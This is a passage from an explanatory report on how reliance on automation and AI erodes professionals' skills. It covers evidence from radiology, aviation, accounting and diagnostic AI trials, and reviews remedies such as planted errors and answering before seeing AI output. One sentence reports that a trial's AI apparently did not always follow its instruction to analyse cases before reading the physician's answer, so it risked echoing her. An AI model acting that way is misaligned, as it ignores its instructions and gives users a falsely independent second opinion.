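Of these radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with the software and others without. When Lehman and colleagues compared each radiologist's readings with and without it, the odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because this compares the same people, the difference can't be explained by less able radiologists choosing to use the software. However, the two sets of mammograms may have come from different clinics or different kinds of patient,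 and the confidence interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect.

Radiologists may have looked less carefully at areas the software hadn't marked, as the British readers in the eye-tracking study seem to have done. That would be a problem with how they worked while the software was on rather than deskilling, since the same people did better without it. Neither study tested whether radiologists' unaided reading got worse over years of use, so the two studies, though large, can't settle the question raised by the Polish colonoscopy results.

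### What faded, what lasted and why

Pilots retained their skill at handling the controls well, probably because they had practised it until it needed little thought. They were less able to retain the skills of navigating without the computer and following up a strange reading, and accountants were less able to retain the skill of working out depreciation. These tasks depend on keeping track of a situation and knowing what should come next, which the automation had been doing for them. Radiologists still had to read every image, so they kept most of their practice when using the software.

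Pilots, accountants and radiologists also learned of their errors at different speeds. A pilot who drifts off course can see it within seconds if she checks her instruments. The accountants heard from the tax office when a report was unclear, but the program prevented nearly all such queries, and the first complaints came months after its removal. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for a year or more.

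Pilots also work under rules that limit how long they can go without flying, while the accountants were legally responsible for their reports but never had to show that they could produce one alone. But regulation hadn't maintained the skills pilots rarely used. Those who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

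### Is drafted reasoning like an autopilot?

An AI tool that suggests a diagnosis or drafts a legal argument takes over the kind of thinking that the pilots and accountants were worst at doing alone. If the comparison holds, professionals who use such a tool for years can expect their reasoning to fade sooner than their manual skills. An endoscopist might still steer the camera as well as before but become slower to recognise what it shows.

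The comparison with language models is open to doubt. The accountants' program followed fixed rules and rarely seemed to make mistakes, so they had little to catch. Language models make more varied errors, and in the flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing. A user who regularly has to correct drafts gets practice at correcting, at least on the errors she notices, but she will get less practice as the models improve.

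When an AI drafts an argument, the user also sees the reasoning. The accountants' program could explain its calculations, but only through a separate function that they rarely opened. A physician who reads an AI's argument for diagnosing pneumonia at least reviews the relevant signs each time. It is uncertain whether this maintains her skill, because she reads the signs instead of recalling them and can skip to the conclusion.

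The fields also differ in when people need the old skill. Pilots need it most when the automation stops or behaves strangely, and the accountants needed it when their program disappeared. Both events were eventually hard to miss. A physician needs her own judgement whenever the AI is wrong, which may be several times a week, but she may never see anything like the accountants' mismatched balance sheets to show her that she has lost skill.

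## Which skills to keep, and what keeps them

If an AI is better at diagnosis than a physician ever was, her hospital might accept that her diagnostic skill will fade. Keeping it up would take time she could spend with patients or on learning something new.

### The case for letting a skill go

Surgeons have already faced the question of which older skills to keep. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen, and so couldn't deal with complications. Fifteen to 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications, though apparently not all, without open surgery. Nobody could be sure in advance that the technology would improve enough. But if hospitals had made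 every surgeon keep up the old technique, much of that training would have gone unused.

AI now scores much higher than doctors on some tests of diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that its system, MAI-DxO, solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, explains the method. The doctor or AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while a language model with access to the case file reveals only what they ask for.

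According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians without references solved only 22% of the hard cases. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The emergency result matters more for everyday work, because few patients resemble the hard cases that a medical journal publishes. The study compared the AI with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists, and didn't measure outcomes for real patients. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital in which patients talk to the system and physicians independently assess the same patients.

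Some medical AI already works without a specialist checking each result. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for eye damage on its own. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, which met the targets set in advance for American regulators. If a system like this works well enough alone, a clinic has little reason to make its staff practise reading the same images.

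### Whether a human check helps a stronger AI

Keeping a physician's skill so that she can check the AI makes sense only if her checks improve the result. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. She corrects a share *r* of its errors, but also replaces a share *s* of its right answers with wrong ones. The final accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × r − a × s

Her changes raise accuracy only if r / s is greater than a / (1 − a). If the AI is right 80% of the time, she has to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

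A physician who corrects 40% of an AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones would raise the accuracy of an 80% accurate AI to 84%. She would lower the accuracy of a 90% accurate AI to 89.5%, and that of a 99% accurate AI to about 94%. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, however, and a physician who spoils two trivial answers but prevents one death has still done something useful.

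*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but did better than either alone when the people were better. The average loss came from decision tasks, while people and AI creating content together tended to gain. Among the studies from 2022 and 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear overall effect.

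The medical trials with language models follow the first of these patterns. Sánchez describes one by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on both. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues showed GPT-5's suggestions to clinicians diagnosing difficult kidney cases. The last row of the table is an example that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) takes from Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis.

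| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written medical cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Written medical cases, GPT-4 set up to collaborate | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| A decision task from the 106 experiments | 55% | 69% | 73% |

AI helped in most of these trials, but people would have scored even higher if they had handed in the AI's answer. The exception may be the second row, where the gap between the physicians and the AI alone could have been due to chance.

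In the kidney trial, most of the accuracy clinicians lost came from rejecting good advice. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong, but clinicians switched to the right answer in only 85 of them. Of 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where the AI agreed with the clinician, so one in 69 understates how often wrong advice misled people. Even so, these clinicians would have gained more from recognising good diagnoses they hadn't thought of than from becoming more suspicious.

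Having a person review a stronger AI's work doesn't always make the results worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of court cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. The reviewer has to decide whether the claim meets a list of requirements. Reviewers with AI generally did better than either reviewers or the AI alone, and caught most of the AI's mistakes. This may be because separate requirements are easier to check than a diagnosis.

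In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people could answer only about a third of a set of questions alone, but got 81.7% right with help from two AIs. Choosing the better AI for each question would have given about 75%. People rarely gave an answer that neither AI had suggested, so they contributed mostly by judging between answers.

When employers try to save money by using people only where the AI is unsure, those people may repeat its mistakes if they see its output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items where the AI was unsure, 46 of which it had answered correctly. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46. On the other 76, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People shown the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not, although an independent opinion would have been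 most useful on those items.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how an AI's help can make someone less accurate. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with an AI than without one. But if she and the AI have looked at the same evidence and she treats its agreement as independent confirmation, she counts that evidence twice. In the model, making the AI more capable can then make the pair less accurate. She adds most when she knows something the AI doesn't. For example, an emergency physician who reads the same notes as the tool may contribute little unless she also examines the patient and finds something nobody recorded, such as swollen ankles.

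AI and specialists can work well together in breast cancer screening. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

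### Which skills are still needed

The first reply to the obsolescence argument is that computers fail. At the meeting Tanner covered, Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there. But short outages don't justify keeping every skill. Suppose an AI is unavailable for ten of every 1,000 emergency patients, and Microsoft's scores hold in practice. If the physicians' own accuracy fell from 47% to 37%, they would misdiagnose one more patient per 1,000. A cyberattack that shut the system down for a month would be far worse. The threat of outages is a reason for staff to stay skilled at handling common and urgent problems, such as recognising heart failure, but not for every physician to stay good at diagnosing rare diseases.

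Catching the AI's rare errors takes a narrower skill. Once a system is right 99% of the time, reviewing every answer can do more harm than good, as the formula shows. A physician needs to know what the system's dangerous mistakes look like and which patients it tends to get wrong, and to leave its other answers alone. She also needs to know enough medicine to see why an answer is wrong, since nobody can list all the errors in advance.

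Cases unlike those the AI learned from might require broader expertise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings, argues that humans cope better with unfamiliar cases. The evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Confirmation bias*, people with AI did three difficult tasks and were no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

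The concern is still reasonable for some patients. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) warns that the data behind AI systems may underrepresent rural communities. A rural doctor therefore has reason to keep her ability to take a history, examine a patient, work from basic physiology and notice when a patient is unusual.

But even the best clinician can't see some AI failures. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out such rates. To detect this kind of failure, a hospital needs people who can compare an AI's outputs with what happened to patients, which takes statistical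 skill more than bedside skill.

Legal responsibility is a different kind of reason to keep a skill. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They think clinicians must still remain accountable for treatment, because someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result. Their argument supports keeping the skills of discussing options and making decisions with patients more than it supports practising unaided diagnosis.

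Even so, a doctor who signs for a diagnosis must be able to defend it. Sánchez notes that a clinician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or ignoring a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Lawmakers could shift liability to hospitals or AI companies, though, so this reason for keeping a skill depends on the law staying as it is.

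The last reply is that someone has to judge the next AI. In the trials by Goh and Everett, expert physicians graded the answers without knowing whose they were. In another study that Sánchez reviews, clinical experts judged only 56% of GPT-4's summaries of how 184 diseases typically appear good enough for teaching. Developers can use confirmed diagnoses for part of this work, but treatment plans have no single right answer to compare with. This argument supports keeping deep, independent expertise, though perhaps in far fewer people. However, a profession that trains only a handful of experts can't be sure they will be good.

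### Planting errors in live work

Airports have used planted errors for more than 20 years. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The security officer decides whether to flag the bag, then learns that the threat was artificial. Managers can calculate each officer's detection rate, and officers get feedback that real bombs are too rare to provide.

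An employer could also plant errors in AI output. The share of planted errors that a worker catches reflects both how often she checks and how well she recognises errors. If the employer also records whether she opened the source document, it can begin to tell whether she has stopped checking or lost the skill. Learning which planted errors she missed would also correct the paralegal's belief that her tool is flawless.

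The airport method is a well-established way to measure performance. It is harder to show whether it makes officers better at finding real bombs, because there are too few of them to measure an improvement. There is some support for the idea, since Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with feedback reduced misses. Evans and colleagues slipped known cancers into normal screening work, but to measure misses, not to reduce them. Nobody seems to have tested whether planted errors keep professionals checking AI output over months of routine work.

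Measuring one person takes many planted errors. If the paralegal catches ten of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and narrowing this to ten points either side would take about 100 planted errors. A firm might therefore learn more about a whole department than about any one employee. Each planted error also takes up her time, and the firm has to make sure none reaches a client. In a hospital, the software would have to withdraw a planted false diagnosis before anyone acted on it. People might also get better at spotting planted errors but not real ones, which may look different.

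### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A physician who forms her own view before seeing the AI's answer gets practice and has something to compare that answer with. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians either to see the AI's assessment at the start or to write their own first. Those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that matters most for treatment, those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher.

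This doesn't show that answering first is a bad idea. The AI was better than the physicians, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors or test anyone without AI afterwards, so they didn't measure whether answering first helps physicians catch the AI's errors or keep their own skill. Xu and colleagues found that physicians deferred more to a skin-disease tool when they saw its suggestion before forming a view.

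Answering first took about a minute longer per case on average (688 seconds instead of 631), a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the difference was a minute and a half and less likely to be due to chance. At that rate, a physician with 20 such cases a day would spend an extra half hour on them.

The method also depends on an honest first attempt. In the kidney trial, clinicians who were about to see GPT-5's suggestion got 25.4% of cases right on their first answer, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally able, but the AI group was somewhat less experienced, which may explain part of the gap. Some clinicians may also have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise, and making hurried guesses is a poor way to practise.

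Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. An AI that has already read the physician's answer may repeat it, and she could mistake this for an independent second opinion. A safer design would withhold her answer until the AI has given its own.

### Regular work without AI

Another way to maintain a skill is to use it regularly without help. The colonoscopy studies are the closest evidence, and they conflict. The Japanese doctors who switched between working with and without AI kept up their unaided detection, but the Polish doctors, who also switched, did not. No trial has compared scheduled sessions without AI to constant AI use, so nobody knows how many sessions would be enough.

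These sessions can harm patients. In the combined colonoscopy trials, the software raised detection by eight percentage points. If a doctor does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and leaves the software off for one in ten, she will miss adenomas in about eight patients that she would have found with it. Working without the AI does more harm when the AI is better. Going by Microsoft's scores for emergency cases, a doctor who made 100 diagnoses without AI would make 33 more mistakes. For a task like that, she should practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would take time but put no patient at risk.

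Aviation has tried the same approach. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for instance when their workload was low. Hand-flying during a quiet part of a real flight adds little risk, because the autopilot is available and a second pilot is watching. But the advice may target the wrong skill, since the pilots Casner and colleagues tested still flew well by hand and had more trouble with navigation and faulty instruments. Rehearsing a few familiar failures in training didn't seem to have helped.

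That suggests a physician's sessions should require her to come up with the diagnosis and decide what to check next, on cases varied enough that she can't predict them. Typing her own notes for a day would do much less for her reasoning.

### Rotating and auditing reviewers

If reviewers check less because they keep approving the same AI's work, a team could rotate them. Yu and colleagues propose this for software, along with second inspections after a long run of approvals and showing reviewers their own approval rates beside the defects found later, but they tested none of these measures.

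Rotating reviewers would help if repetition itself makes people careless. But the team would lose some of what its reviewers had learned about working with an agent, and each new reviewer would need time to learn the project.

Auditing long runs of approvals works only where approval is far from automatic. If each decision is independent, a reviewer who approves 42% of changes has about a one in 6,000 chance of approving ten in a row, so a run of ten is worth checking. People who approve 97% of an agent's requests would approve ten in a row about 74% of the time, which would give auditors too many runs to check.

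The display looks the most promising of the three because it gives reviewers feedback on outcomes. A reviewer whose approvals have risen can see whether defects have stayed flat, which is some reason to carry on, or have risen too, which is a reason to slow down. But the display can only include defects that somebody has found, and using it to rank staff would tempt them to reject good code.

### Testing trainees without AI

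An exam without AI can show whether a trainee has learned to do the job alone. The randomised trials of learning used such tests and found, for example, that a chatbot giving hints improved students' practice but not their exam results.

An exam taken without AI measures a skill and may also motivate trainees to build it, but the trials didn't test whether regular exams prevent never-skilling. Schools would have to supervise these exams, since some developers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after being told not to. The exams would also need a second part in which trainees review AI outputs, some of them wrong, because a doctor could pass the first part and still accept a wrong answer that reads well. The second part should also include correct answers that trainees are unlikely to think of, to test whether they reject good advice as the kidney specialists did.

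Sánchez suggests periodically auditing how well qualified doctors work without AI, and recording how often they disagree with it or override it. He says this is his own proposal and needs testing. A high override rate could mean careful checking or stubbornness, so a hospital would also have to find out whether the overrides were correct.

Courses on AI are a more common remedy, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the AI itself. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who had taken an AI course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. This comparison shows that the model helped trained physicians, but it doesn't show whether the training helped. In the earlier Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered scores even among physicians who had taken such a course.

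### What medical organisations recommend

The most detailed method for supervising trainees is DEFT-AI, from Abdulnour and colleagues' 2025 review. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation for using AI. Supervisors ask trainees for their diagnosis and how they used AI to reach it, then for the evidence for and against it and whether they verified what the AI told them. The supervisors then give feedback on the trainees' reasoning, teach whatever they were missing and advise them on how to use AI next time.

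The method fits the theory of how skill forms, because the trainee has to explain his thinking and gets a correction. It would also expose a copied diagnosis that looks fine in the notes. But it is untested, and it needs a supervisor who has time and could have made the diagnosis herself. If she learned with AI too, she may miss the same errors he does.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has drawn up a curriculum on AI for endoscopists. Such a curriculum could teach them what the software tends to miss. No trial seems to have measured whether endoscopists who follow it maintain their detection rate when they work without AI.

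In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy opposing AI as a substitute for physician review when insurers decide what to cover. The AMA wants physicians with appropriate expertise to review those decisions, which assumes that the profession will keep producing such physicians. A commentary in Physicians Practice (2026) argues that trainees should develop foundational skills before they rely on AI, and that doctors should record why they followed or overrode it. Written reasons would give auditors something more useful to examine than a bare approval. But writing them takes time, and a doctor in a hurry could paste in the AI's explanation.

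The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality looks to other industries for lessons and recommends clear accountability and training that covers both human judgement and the strengths and limits of automation. But the airline pilots' results show that even years of regulated training can leave gaps.

DistilINFO, a health technology news site, reports that the Brooklyn Hospital Center requires all staff, new or experienced, to understand a task independently before they use AI for it. Dr Amirfar of the hospital compares this to learning multiplication before using a calculator. The rule could protect beginners from never learning a skill, but an experienced doctor who meets it today can still lose that skill over the next five years.

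Banner Health instead scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. This could keep out software that gives beginners finished answers, if the reviewers can predict how trainees will use it. By late October, hospitals were adding safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgement as they adopted AI, as Diaz (2026) describes in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*.

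No one has tested whether any of these hospital rules preserves skill. A hospital group could test one cheaply by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its departments. Staff in every department would diagnose the same cases without AI at the start and again a year later.
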